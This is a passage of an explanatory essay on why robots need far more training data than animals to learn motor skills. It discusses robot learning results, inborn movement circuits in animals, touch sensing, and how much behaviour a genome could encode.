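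The failures follow from the design. The program sometimes missed a kettle's spout, because the spout is small compared with the body, and turned the gripper the wrong way round. Plugs and small keys need millimetre accuracy, but a robot replaying a recording can't correct itself if it starts slightly off. Fabric also caused trouble because the robot couldn't respond to the way the fabric moved.

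This robot uses more information than a single demonstration provides. Existing vision networks, trained on other data, find and track the object. People also supplied priors. The researchers decided that every task has two phases and assumed that a tool would sit in the gripper the same way every time. The person recording each demonstration chose where the second phase began.

The experiment is still strong evidence that priors can replace demonstrations. Splitting the movement into two phases helped even when Dreczkowski and colleagues used the same type of network throughout. They estimate that with fewer than ten demonstrations per task, methods using the split were about ten times as data-efficient as the single policy. But a prior that saves data on simple tasks can limit performance on harder ones, and the split's advantage shrank as data grew. The split methods had nearly stopped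 improving by 50 demonstrations, while the single policy was improving faster, and the researchers expect it to overtake them eventually.

### Learning by trial and error on real robots

Two projects from 2022 suggested that reinforcement learning, which has a reputation for needing enormous numbers of trials, could work quickly on real robots. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes. DayDreamer used a world model, so that a robot could also practise inside the model between real attempts. Walking suits trial and error because every step gives information about speed and balance, whereas a failed attempt to fold a box may give only one bit of information. Another way to avoid large numbers of real trials is to run many trials in simulation.

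Newer projects usually start from a pretrained model. This helps because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a pretrained robot already succeeds some of the time. Physical Intelligence introduced such a method with its π*0.6 model in November 2025. In March 2026 it announced another that uses a "few hours of data" to speed up precise tasks.

The practice can then benefit other models. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models, including those π*0.6 produced while it was learning to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. Without extra training for each task, π0.7 performed about as well as the specialised versions, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. It did worse when the developers left recordings of earlier models' own attempts out of its training data.

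Animals can't copy practice from one to another as robots can. A squirrel that has learned to leap from a springy beam in five trials can't pass those trials on to another squirrel. Because robots can share practice, they may need less new data as a group even if each learning algorithm remains inefficient. Sharing also makes sample efficiency harder to measure. For example, π0.7 needed no additional espresso data, but only because another robot had already practiced the task.

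### Levine's case for real-world data

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks robots will eventually collect much of their data by working. He told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that a robot that does one job well enough to be useful can use the experience it gathers in the world to improve and take on more jobs. He calls this a flywheel, and he cares more about when it starts than about when robots will be finished.

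Levine gives two reasons why this might work for household tasks. A robot can usually see that it has folded a T-shirt badly and try again, whereas mistakes in driving are harder to recover from. People working alongside a robot also have a reason to help it. While working on π0.5, his team found that once the model was good enough, they could improve it by telling it what to do next, without controlling the robot's arms.

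π0.7 provides some evidence for this second point. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, because the task has many stages. A person then talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The developers used those instructions to train a second policy that gives the robot its next step. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as with a coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements. Coaching of this kind uses very little new data, but it depends on a model that already understands the instructions and can carry out each step.

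Levine's view of algorithms differs from Sutskever's. He told Patel that progress probably doesn't require profoundly different ideas, only the right combination of known ones, though he added that finding it could be just as hard. His median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years. He has a commercial interest in this forecast, but his position is a serious alternative to premise 4. If known methods are enough once robots have the right data and prior knowledge, a missing algorithm is not the main obstacle.

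Readers who replied to Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* took it to argue that simulations, videos of people and handheld grippers can supplement real robot data but not replace it. In this view, people have to decide how these sources correspond to a robot's own experience, and models get better at distinguishing the sources from that experience as they improve. One reader objected that tennis players build most of their skill through drills before facing strong opponents, so the question is how much real experience a learner needs.

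GEN-1 needed only about an hour on a robot for each task, which suggests that robots can need very little experience of their own. Xiaomi's model needed thousands of hours of robot data before fine-tuning. Both results fit the claim that robots need some experience of their own, but they weaken any claim that most of the data must come from robots. They are not evidence that real-world data is unnecessary, because people recorded the pretraining data while handling real objects.

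### Which animals to compare with which robots

Because earlier practice counts too, the table separates robots that start from nothing from robots that have already learned other tasks.

| | Robot results | Fair animal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without experience | Smith, Kostrikov and Levine's robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes. Without pretraining, a version of GEN-0 averaged 19 per cent on three tasks in tests by Generalist. | A newborn animal or an infant learning its first movements, with allowance for what is inborn |
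| Experienced learner given a new task | Generalist reports 59 per cent success after one short demonstration and 83 per cent after five minutes of data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports 75 per cent on harder tasks after less than ten hours. | An animal or person with related skills, such as a squirrel on a springier branch or an adult using an extra thumb |

Much of the apparent gap between robots and animals comes from comparing across the rows, such as comparing an adult's few minutes with a robotic thumb to all of GEN-1's pretraining, or to a robot that starts from random settings.

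The first row does not clearly favour animals. The robot learned to walk in twenty minutes, which is very fast, although walking is easier for a stable four-legged robot than for a child on two legs.

The gap in the second row is now small for short, simple tasks, where robots can make a reasonable attempt after seconds or minutes of new data. It is probably still large for tasks that need dexterity or many steps. Xiaomi's model still failed a quarter of the time after hours of data per task, and π0.7 needed a coach to use an air fryer. A better test would give people and robots the same new task on the same machine and count the trials each needs to reach the same success rate. The shirt-folding comparison comes close, but it stopped before either side had time to learn.

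## Inborn movement, the body and touch

A zebra foal can run after its mother within minutes of birth. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that this skill is "baked in", not learned by trial and error. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. If this is true of movement in general, animals need few trials because they have little left to learn, and a robot without the same inborn circuits has to learn much more.

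Karpathy doesn't apply this to every movement, because he thinks people use reinforcement learning for simple motor tasks such as throwing at a hoop. He also agreed with Patel that genes can't specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have supplied learning algorithms too. His example still raises the question of how much movement animals inherit, and whether this explains how fast they learn the rest.

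### Circuits that make a rhythm

A *central pattern generator* is a circuit that produces rhythmic movement without rhythmic input. *Cortical contributions to locomotor primitives in toddlers and adults* places the generators for walking in the lower spinal cord, among neurons that drive the motor neurons. In the simplest textbook version, two groups of neurons inhibit each other. One group bends the leg until its activity fades, then the other straightens it, and the cycle repeats. The brain only has to start the circuit and set its speed.

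Engineers often model two legs as a pair of linked oscillators:

dφ₁/dt = 2πf + w sin(φ₂ − φ₁ + ψ)

dφ₂/dt = 2πf + w sin(φ₁ − φ₂ − ψ)

φ₁ and φ₂ are how far each leg is through its cycle, f is the number of cycles per second, and w is the link's strength. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between the legs, δ = φ₁ − φ₂, changes at the rate −2w sin(δ − ψ), so it settles at ψ. If ψ is half a cycle, the legs alternate, as in walking, and if ψ is zero, they move together, as in a hop. A learner with this circuit can change its gait by changing only ψ, while a network that starts from random settings has to learn to produce a rhythm.

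Animals have such circuits before they can walk. Rat pups held in the air can alternate their legs by day 5 and move them together by day 10, according to *Gait Transitions in Human Infants*, but they don't walk independently until day 14. Researchers also cut the spinal cords of kittens aged 6 to 17 days, and the kittens could walk, trot and gallop afterward, so the brain can't have been coordinating their hind legs. However, uninjured kittens walk imperfectly at about a month and normally only at about six weeks, so a stepping rhythm alone is not enough to walk well.

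Reflexes add quick corrections to the rhythm. When something suddenly stretches a muscle, a spinal reflex pulls the limb back within about 30 milliseconds, and a response from the cortex follows 20 to 30 milliseconds later. Zhang and Deng describe the command to a muscle as largely the sum of the brain's decision, the rhythm and the reflexes. A robot policy that has to produce all three from camera images has more to learn than the part of an animal's brain that decides where to go.

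### Newborn babies' steps

Newborn babies also make stepping movements when someone holds them upright with their feet on a surface. *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules* reports that premature babies do this from about 30 weeks after conception, and that babies born without most of their brain do it too. The spinal cord and brainstem must therefore be able to produce the movement mostly by themselves.

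Researchers recorded the activity of babies' leg muscles and broke it down mathematically into a few basic patterns. Newborns had two, one active while the leg supported the body and the other while it swung forward. Toddlers taking their first independent steps had the same two, plus new ones timed to the foot touching down and lifting off. The new patterns probably help slow the body and push it forward. Newborn rats have nearly the same two patterns as newborn babies, which suggests that people inherited them from a distant ancestor.

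This is good evidence that walking builds on inborn movements, but the patterns are a compact description of muscle activity and don't prove that the spinal cord has a separate circuit for each. The recordings also can't show whether the two later patterns matured or were learned, since babies kick and crawl in the months between. Babies may be using their inborn patterns to explore. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development* found that newborns activate a few patterns in highly variable ways, while toddlers have more patterns and use them more consistently. We would expect this from trial and error that starts with a small set of useful movements.

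The stepping usually disappears within weeks. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* explains that babies quickly gain fat, which makes their legs too heavy to lift when they are upright. Scientists once thought that the maturing brain suppressed the stepping. Babies who practise stepping can keep doing it. So the body can prevent a movement that the nervous system can still produce, and practice affects even an inborn skill.

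### Counting from conception

Hoofed animals walk within hours of birth, while human babies take about a year. The size of this gap depends on whether age is counted from birth or conception, so it doesn't by itself show that humans have more to learn. Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009), in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset*, measured the time from conception to walking in 24 species of mammal. Adult brain mass accounted for 94 per cent of the variation between species, and a difference in leg anatomy for another 3.8 per cent. Humans walked at about the age the model predicted for a mammal with such a large brain.

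A zebra's pregnancy lasts about a year, so the foal takes its first steps about a year after conception, compared with about 21 months for a child. Sheep and elk can also run soon after birth, and *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that they evolved longer pregnancies to make this possible. Their brains don't mature unusually fast, and the circuits for walking don't mature before the rest of the brain. The foal still needs time to develop, but most of that time is before birth.

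These results support Karpathy, because if animals had to learn to walk by practising on the ground, the date of birth should matter more. They don't rule out learning, though. Foetuses move, so time since conception includes some practice as well as growth. Brain mass could be related to how much an animal has to learn as well as to how long its brain takes to grow. And a model that explains nearly all the variation between species, from mice to elephants, could still miss differences of weeks or months between two children, where one would look for effects of practice.

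### What happens without practice

A more direct test is to prevent practice and see whether the skill appears anyway. In 1926 the American psychologist Leonard Carmichael raised salamander and frog embryos in water containing an anaesthetic, which stopped them from moving but let them grow. Once untreated embryos of the same age were swimming, he moved the anaesthetised ones to fresh water. After a short delay, they swam about as well as the others. He then anaesthetised animals that could already swim, and they took about as long to start again, so the delay in the first group was probably the drug wearing off.

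This is strong evidence that these animals don't need to practise swimming. But young amphibians swim by bending from side to side, which is simpler than balancing on legs. The experiment didn't test whether they would need practice for anything harder. Nobody could do the same experiment on babies, so researchers have studied families who restrict their babies' movement by custom.

Hopi mothers in Arizona traditionally bound their babies to cradleboards for much of the day. In 1940 Wayne and Marsena Dennis compared these babies with Hopi babies whose mothers had given up the custom, and found that both groups started walking at about 15 months on average. This suggests that babies can miss a lot of early leg movement without a delay in walking. But the bound babies spent part of each day off the board, and more as they grew, so they may have had enough practice in the months just before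 walking. The age at which children start walking also doesn't show how well they walk afterwards.

In Tajikistan, many families keep babies in a *gahvora*, a cradle that binds the arms and legs, for long periods and often well into the second year. Lana Karasik, Karen Adolph and colleagues found that these babies tended to sit, crawl and walk later than international norms, although older children seemed to have caught up. Longer restriction may therefore delay walking. The comparison can't prove that the cradle was the cause, because Tajik babies differ from those used to set the norms in other ways, possibly including diet and health. The older children may have caught up because they needed little practice, or because they got plenty once they were free.

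The evidence for inborn movement is strongest for rhythm and weakest for the control of balance and direction that useful walking also requires. This evidence also concerns movements that whole species share. *Motor Development* (2015) says that babies have, and robots lack, "an endless variety of behavior" suited to the situation. Robots have become more versatile since 2015, but a pattern generator still wouldn't explain the variety in babies' behavior.

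### Old skills and new ones

Sutskever accepts that inheritance may explain ancient skills such as locomotion. But he told Patel that people also learn recent skills, such as mathematics, quickly and reliably, which suggests they may have "better machine learning, period". The question is whether any motor skill supports the same conclusion.

Driving is recent, but it depends on old abilities such as judging distance and moving the arms and feet. Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving, and he accepts that evolution might explain even that. Pianos are recent too, but people could move their fingers separately long before pianos existed. People also learn to use the extra thumb and teleoperation in minutes or hours by drawing on movements they already know. Learning a new skill quickly may therefore show only that people are good at combining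 old abilities.

A better test would be a task that existing patterns of movement don't fit. Controlling a mirrored cursor comes close, because people's usual corrections push the hand the wrong way. People can still learn the task, but mostly by aiming deliberately. Evolution could hardly have prepared them for a mirrored cursor, so this supports Sutskever, but on reasoning rather than on the fine adjustment of movement. Mice were very slow to learn an equally unnatural rule about a steering wheel. Reasoning may matter more than anything specific to movement for learning unnatural tasks quickly.

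Sutskever also describes an inherited ability that could make a recent skill easier to learn. A teenager learning to drive can immediately sense how badly it is going, without an instructor's verdict. He compares this to a *value function*, the part of some reinforcement learning systems that estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. He suspects that emotions built in by evolution shape the human version. He has read about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and remained articulate, but could take hours to choose his socks.

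If evolution gave people a general value function, meaning a general sense of whether an attempt is going well, it would help them learn even skills that are only a few decades old. Learning such a skill quickly would then be evidence against a detailed inborn prior for that skill, but not against inheritance. This matters a lot for premise 3, which says that data from ancestors can't make up the difference. It matters less for premise 4, because a general value function is part of a learning algorithm even if it is inherited. Engineers could try to build one without repeating the evolution that produced it.

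### What the body contributes

Karpathy and Sutskever both compare what is in the learner's brain. A body can also make a task easier by leaving less for the brain or policy to get right.

Muscles work in opposing pairs. The difference between their pulls turns the joint, and the sum sets its stiffness, so a person can hold the same position loosely or firmly. Most robot policies output only a target position, 5 to 50 times a second. A separate controller then pushes the joint towards the target, often with a fixed stiffness that the policy can't change. In one direction, the force is roughly

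F = k(x* − x)

where x* is the target position, x is the actual position and k is the stiffness. Suppose a robot's target is 5 millimetres inside a tabletop. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the robot presses on the table with 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. At 200 newtons per metre, it presses with 1 newton, and the same mistake does no harm.

Zhang and Deng give the example of a rod that has to move along a curved slot. A person pushes firmly along the slot and lets the hand give way sideways, so the walls guide the rod. A stiff robot needs an exact model of the curve, because every error presses the rod against a wall. It would probably need more demonstrations to learn the task, and a better learning algorithm would solve a problem that a softer arm avoids.

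A robot's body doesn't have to be soft, because software can imitate a spring if the motors can produce a chosen force. On a stiff arm, the software can instead read a force sensor at the wrist and shift the arm's target position whenever the arm meets resistance. So some of the apparent advantage of animals' bodies is a design choice, which automated researchers could also work on. Physical springs in a leg still react faster than software, because they need no sensing or computation.

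### A robot dog with a built-in rhythm

The robot dog Morti, which Felix Ruppert and Alexander Badri-Spröwitz described in 2022, combines springy legs, a pattern generator and learning. The pattern generator, a program with linked oscillators like those above, sends a rhythm to the legs, and sensors in the feet detect when each foot touches the ground. If a foot lands earlier or later than programmed, a reflex adjusts the rhythm for that step.

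The program starts without a description of the legs or their springs, so its rhythm fits them badly and the reflexes must keep correcting it. A learning algorithm tests different settings for the rhythm and keeps those that need fewer corrections. Morti learned to walk well in about an hour. It also used less energy because the new rhythm made better use of the springs, although the algorithm was not designed to reduce energy use.

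Morti shows that a robot can learn to walk with little practice when people supply the rhythm and the robot only has to adjust the settings. Karpathy thinks a foal does something similar. Morti doesn't show that a robot needs a built-in rhythm, since Smith, Kostrikov and Levine's robot learned to walk in less time using a general reinforcement learning method. The two robots had different bodies and standards of success, so their times can't be compared directly. A fairer test would be to train Morti with and without its pattern generator, and with stiff legs instead of springy ones.

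Walking suits a built-in rhythm because every step resembles the last. Nobody has an equivalent circuit for loading a dishwasher, where the hand has to do something different with each plate.

### Missing touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots are learning to use their hands from the wrong data. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Videos of people's hands don't record what these receptors sense. If he is right, more video wouldn't help much, and neither would a better algorithm, except where the forces on the hand can be inferred from the images.

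Brooks supports this with a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. This shows how much fingertip touch helps a skilled person. But she still lights the match, using vision, the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of handling small objects. The demonstration doesn't show whether someone could learn the skill without touch, which is closer to the robot's situation.

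He also argues that earlier successes of machine learning depended on processing the data before it reached the network. Speech recognition, for example, used methods that telephone companies had developed to keep speech understandable. There is no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch. Zhang and Deng add that no current touch sensor matches skin in detail, speed and force measurement at once, and that collections of touch data are far smaller than collections of video.

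Objects slip quickly, so a grip must be corrected quickly. People tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after a small slip, before they notice it. The robot policy π0.7 moves for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before it takes a new observation. A plate could hit the floor in that time, no matter how efficiently the policy had learned to hold it.

*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* replies that robot companies already know touch matters. The humanoid Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands, and cameras on a robot's hands can provide some of the same information by showing how an object bends. The essay accepts that touch data is hard to collect by teleoperation, because operators can't easily feel what the robot feels. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, since the robot can use its own sensors while it practises.

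Zhang and Deng describe OmniTacTune, which leaves a robot's visual policy unchanged and trains a small extra network to correct the robot's movements using touch. After 40 to 80 minutes of training, success rates on contact-heavy tasks rose from 5–40 per cent to 85–100 per cent. This gives some support to Brooks's diagnosis but not to his pessimism, because the robot needed so little practice. However, the robot gained both touch and extra practice, so the figures can't separate their effects.

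### What a human operator can do with the same robot

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks the hardware is already good enough for a lot of work. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he points out that teleoperated robots could clean a whole house more than ten years ago. He says they could also have chopped vegetables with simple grippers. If a person can do a job by controlling a robot, the robot's body and sensors don't prevent it, so he concludes that a lack of intelligence is holding robots back.

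This is a strong reply to anyone who says robots can't do housework without human-like hands, but a weaker one to Brooks, who is concerned with the full range of human dexterity. A robot that can do a job may also do it badly. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* mentions a demonstration in which NEO, a home robot whose launch videos were largely teleoperated, spent five minutes trying to load three items into a dishwasher.

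Hausman's argument also doesn't show why robots need so much data. The operator brings inherited abilities, decades of practice and a human way of learning, and teleoperation gives the robot all three at once. The operator can also use what they have learned from touch, even when the robot can't feel anything. For example, someone who has held thousands of glasses knows roughly how hard to squeeze the next one. Touch may therefore be much more important for learning a task than for doing it afterwards.

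π0.7 matched experienced teleoperators in the shirt-folding test. These people already knew how to fold a shirt, so some of their failures probably came from the robot and its controls, which means the hardware could still matter. It will be unclear how many of the model's failures a better learning algorithm could prevent until someone measures how well people can eventually do on the same robot.

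## What evolution can pass on through the genome

The evidence for inborn movement is strongest for rhythms such as stepping, but evolutionary pretraining would mean inheriting much more. Animals inherit mainly through their genomes, so one way to test the idea is to estimate how much information a genome can hold. Patel thinks a genome holds too little to specify a pretrained network. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) starts from similar numbers but argues that most animal behaviour is inherited.

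### Counting the bits

The human genome is a sequence of about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemicals and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole sequence holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives 3 gigabytes, which counts each base as a byte, or 8 bits, but the smaller figure helps his argument. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and storing even one bit for each would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

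Recording whether a synapse is weak or strong could take one bit, but recording which neurons it connects takes many more. Zador points out that picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. A list of 100 trillion connections would therefore need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, could not store the list.

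The settings of a large trained model take up terabytes, too much to fit in the genome, so Patel thinks evolution found good *hyperparameters*, such as the number of layers in a network, and good *loss functions*, which measure the errors that learning tries to reduce. He thinks the equivalent of training still happens after birth.

The arithmetic rules out a complete list of connections, but a genome can produce a working circuit without one, just as a knitting pattern doesn't need to describe every stitch separately.

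### Short rules and small circuits

The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is equally short whether it wires a grid of a thousand neurons or a trillion. Another kind of rule uses molecules on the surfaces of neurons as markers, so that a neuron connects only to neurons with a matching marker. Brains also repeat modules, which lets a genome describe a circuit once and use it many times. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on imitating this process in artificial networks, suggests that inherited modules can help an animal learn during its life as well as help its species evolve.

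The wiring of a small circuit can also fit in the genome without compression. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 neurons, each connected to 100 others. Picking one neuron out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing all 100,000 connections takes about a million bits, or one six-thousandth of the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every possible connection between them would take about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome could hold more than 2,000 such tables.

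How far this applies to movement depends on the circuit. The spinal circuits that produce a stepping rhythm are tiny compared with the whole brain. But the cerebellum, which coordinates and refines movement, contains most of the brain's neurons and has too many connections for a genome to encode each one individually.

Artificial networks vary just as much in size. A network with only 6,092 adjustable numbers can make a simulated cheetah run. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 24 kilobytes, so the human genome could hold about 30,000 copies of them. The image-and-text network inside π0.7 has 4 billion numbers, which at 16 bits each would fill the genome ten times over. Patel's objection therefore applies to inheriting a network like π0.7's, but not to inheriting a simple controller for running.

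### Zador's case for inherited behaviour

Zador argues that animals function well soon after birth because their brains already have much of the right wiring. Squirrels jump between trees within months, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. He doubts that even a clever learning algorithm could produce these abilities from so little experience.

His evidence includes the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of different length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. This is good evidence that a genome can influence a complicated behaviour in detail, but weaker evidence about skill, because the species might dig with much the same movements and differ only in when they turn or stop.

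Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect inherited behaviour. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, and another starts at 50 per cent and takes a month to catch up, more of the first species' young will survive. Learning becomes worthwhile when conditions change too quickly for evolution to keep up, or when it eventually leads to better performance. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, for example, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

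In his account, inheritance and learning work together. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps must be largely inborn, but each map depends on where the rat has been. He suggests the genome's small size may even help, because wiring rules short enough to fit in it are more likely to be general.

### Compressing a trained network

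Zador and his colleagues later tested this idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a large network to do each task and much smaller networks to represent the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. A small network takes the labels of two neurons and produces the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair builds the large network.

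The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small networks to reproduce the connections it had learned. The small networks could only approximate these connections, and the researchers restarted the large network from that approximation. They repeated this cycle, 500 times for the image tasks, which favoured sets of connections that worked well and were easy to compress. The table shows how well the large network did after these cycles, without further training.

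| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94 per cent correct, against 98 per cent for a fully trained network |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79 per cent correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76 per cent correct, against 89 per cent for a fully trained network |
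| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | About 3,500 times | Close to the fully trained level |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9 times | Close to the fully trained level |

When the researchers shuffled the connections that the small networks had produced, accuracy at recognising digits fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. The small networks must therefore have stored the pattern of connections, not just their typical strengths.

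The cheetah task is the only one in the table about controlling a body. Compression reduced its network to about 1,200 numbers, which take up about 5 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The much larger BeamRider network shrank to about 900 numbers. The cheetah network has a lower compression ratio because it was small to begin with, but the final size matters more than the ratio because the compressed version is what has to fit in a genome.

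Compression also changed how the cheetah moved. Uncompressed networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Compressed networks made it run normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome favours general solutions, although the evidence comes from a simple simulated body with six powered joints.

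Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that evolution doesn't work like their training method. In each cycle, the small networks copied what the large one had learned, as if an animal's practice rewrote the genes it passed to its young. The experiment shows that compact descriptions of skilled networks exist, but it doesn't show that natural selection could find them in the same way.

Other researchers have used methods closer to natural selection. Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) evolved only the probabilities that different types of neuron connect. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), some of the resulting networks could control movement without learning. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports an 8.4-fold "competence advantage" over randomly wired networks for networks grown from a compact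 genome. The comparison included only 65 competent random networks. It also included no other compact encoding, so the advantage may not depend on growth in particular.

### A better start or faster learning

An animal that starts with a skill doesn't necessarily learn faster. In the photograph task, the compressed networks started at a high level but then improved no faster than an ordinary network trained to the same level. Shuvaev and colleagues had expected them to learn faster as well.

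The results for new tasks were mixed. A network that started with connections compressed from the photograph task learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training data instead of 20. It did as well as a network that started with all the original connections, though it inherited only 1/92 as many numbers. But starting with connections from the digit task slowed learning when the new task was to recognise clothes, so whether a prior helps depends on how well it suits the next task.

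In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) found the opposite pattern, in which evolved networks learned faster but started no better. In their simulation, each network practised a task, and the networks that did best afterwards left the most offspring. The offspring inherited the connections their parent had before practising, with small random changes. Selection could therefore favour the ability to learn without passing on anything a parent had learned.

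One task was to learn the attributes of various items, such as that a canary can fly. Networks that had not evolved needed an average of 1,597 passes through the training data to reach the required standard. After 4,000 generations, networks needed 148, although before training they performed no better than the unevolved ones. Each pass reused the same examples, so evolution reduced how much repetition the networks needed but not how many examples. The networks had also evolved on the same task they were tested on, and they inherited every connection, with no genome to limit what was passed on.

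The method failed on the study's motor task, balancing a pole on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations, the networks kept the pole up for about 5 of 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained networks. Networks trained in the ordinary way kept it up for all 1,000, as did networks evolved without practice. The study therefore supports the general idea that evolution can speed up learning, but it is not evidence that evolution can reduce the number of trials that motor learning needs.

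### Inherited rewards

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, suspects that much of the knowledge evolution passes on is in the goals of learning. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, had already proposed that the brain uses many loss functions, which differ between areas and change as the brain develops. Marblestone told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that machine learning researchers have neglected this possibility and prefer simple goals, such as predicting the next word.

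A theory from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with little specific knowledge. The *steering subsystem*, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus, has inborn reflexes and rewards, and its own simple senses. If something small and dark suddenly scuttles towards a person, the steering subsystem makes them flinch. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict these flinches from everything else the person knows. Eventually, being told there is a spider on their back is enough to alarm them. Evolution only had to supply a crude detector, and learning extended the response to situations the person's ancestors never met.

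The same arrangement could help with movement. If babies found falling unpleasant from birth, they could learn which wobbles come before a fall and start correcting them sooner. That would be one way to inherit the kind of value function Sutskever described. Reward functions would also take up little space in the genome. Patel notes that one can be a single line of code. A thousand lines of 80 characters come to 640,000 bits, about one ten-thousandth of the genome.

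Marblestone's main biological evidence is that researchers have found many more specialised cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex. He thinks a circuit that works without learning needs such cells, because their surface molecules determine where they connect. The finding is consistent with his proposal, but it is also consistent with most of the specialised cells serving reflexes or basic bodily functions and having little to do with learning. He calls his idea a "personal hunch", and he doesn't know how much of the genome is used to specify these circuits.

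Experiments with artificial learners give some evidence that a well-chosen reward can speed up learning. Agent57, a program that receives extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat a standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari video games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns points. A reward for novelty is simple to write and useful in many tasks. According to a LessWrong essay on sample efficiency, to which Byrnes replied, rewards suited to a particular animal's way of life are probably harder to rediscover. According to the same essay, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap between people and AI systems, and puts more weight on an undiscovered way of learning with a world model.

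### What a prior is worth in examples

Learning theory offers a way to convert a prior into a number of examples. Suppose a learner considers many possible rules and gives each rule *h* a prior probability P(*h*), with all the probabilities adding up to no more than 1. It then sees *m* independent examples and chooses a rule that fits every one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's error rate on new examples is at most

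(ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

To see why, consider a rule with error rate ε. The chance that it fits all *m* examples by luck is (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). If ε is above the limit in the formula, this chance is less than δP(*h*). The chances for all such rules add up to less than δ, so probably none of them will fit all the examples.

If the learner halves a rule's probability for each bit needed to write it down, a rule of *b* bits has a probability of 2^(−*b*), and ln(1/P(*h*)) is about 0.69*b*. With an error rate of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the learner then needs about 6.9 million examples for a rule a million bits long and about 7,000 for a rule a thousand bits long. The circuit of 1,000 neurons described earlier takes about a million bits to write down as a list of connections. If inherited wiring rules specified all but a thousand of those bits, the learner would need only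 about a thousandth as many examples.

A small genome could therefore replace a lot of data. One per cent of the human genome is 62 million bits. If all of those bits described something an animal would otherwise have to learn from examples, they would replace up to 430 million examples according to the formula.

These figures are guarantees under strict assumptions, not predictions, and motor practice breaks nearly all of those assumptions. The examples have to be independent, but a squirrel's second leap depends on what happened in its first, and successive moments within a leap are even more closely related. New cases also have to resemble the examples, but a robot's mistakes can take it into situations its demonstrations never covered. Small errors accumulate too. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of getting each decision wrong has only a 4 per cent chance of making 30 correct decisions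 in a row. The formula also assumes that some rule fits every example perfectly. Muscles and motors are too variable for that, and without such a rule the number of examples needed can rise steeply.

Other features of motor practice can make learning faster than the formula implies. The formula treats each example only as right or wrong, but a squirrel also finds out how far it missed and in which direction, and can choose its next attempt to correct the mistake. The formula therefore shows how a short inheritance can save a large amount of learning, but it doesn't give the number of trials an animal or a robot needs.

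### Data or algorithm?

Zador describes evolution as a slow way of extracting regularities from the lives of quadrillions of individuals. He suggests that supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled examples, could just as accurately be called "supervised evolution". In his account, evolution is an outer loop that shapes how animals learn, and learning during life is the inner loop. If those ancestral lives count as data, animals have had far more of it than robots have, and premise 3 is hard to defend.

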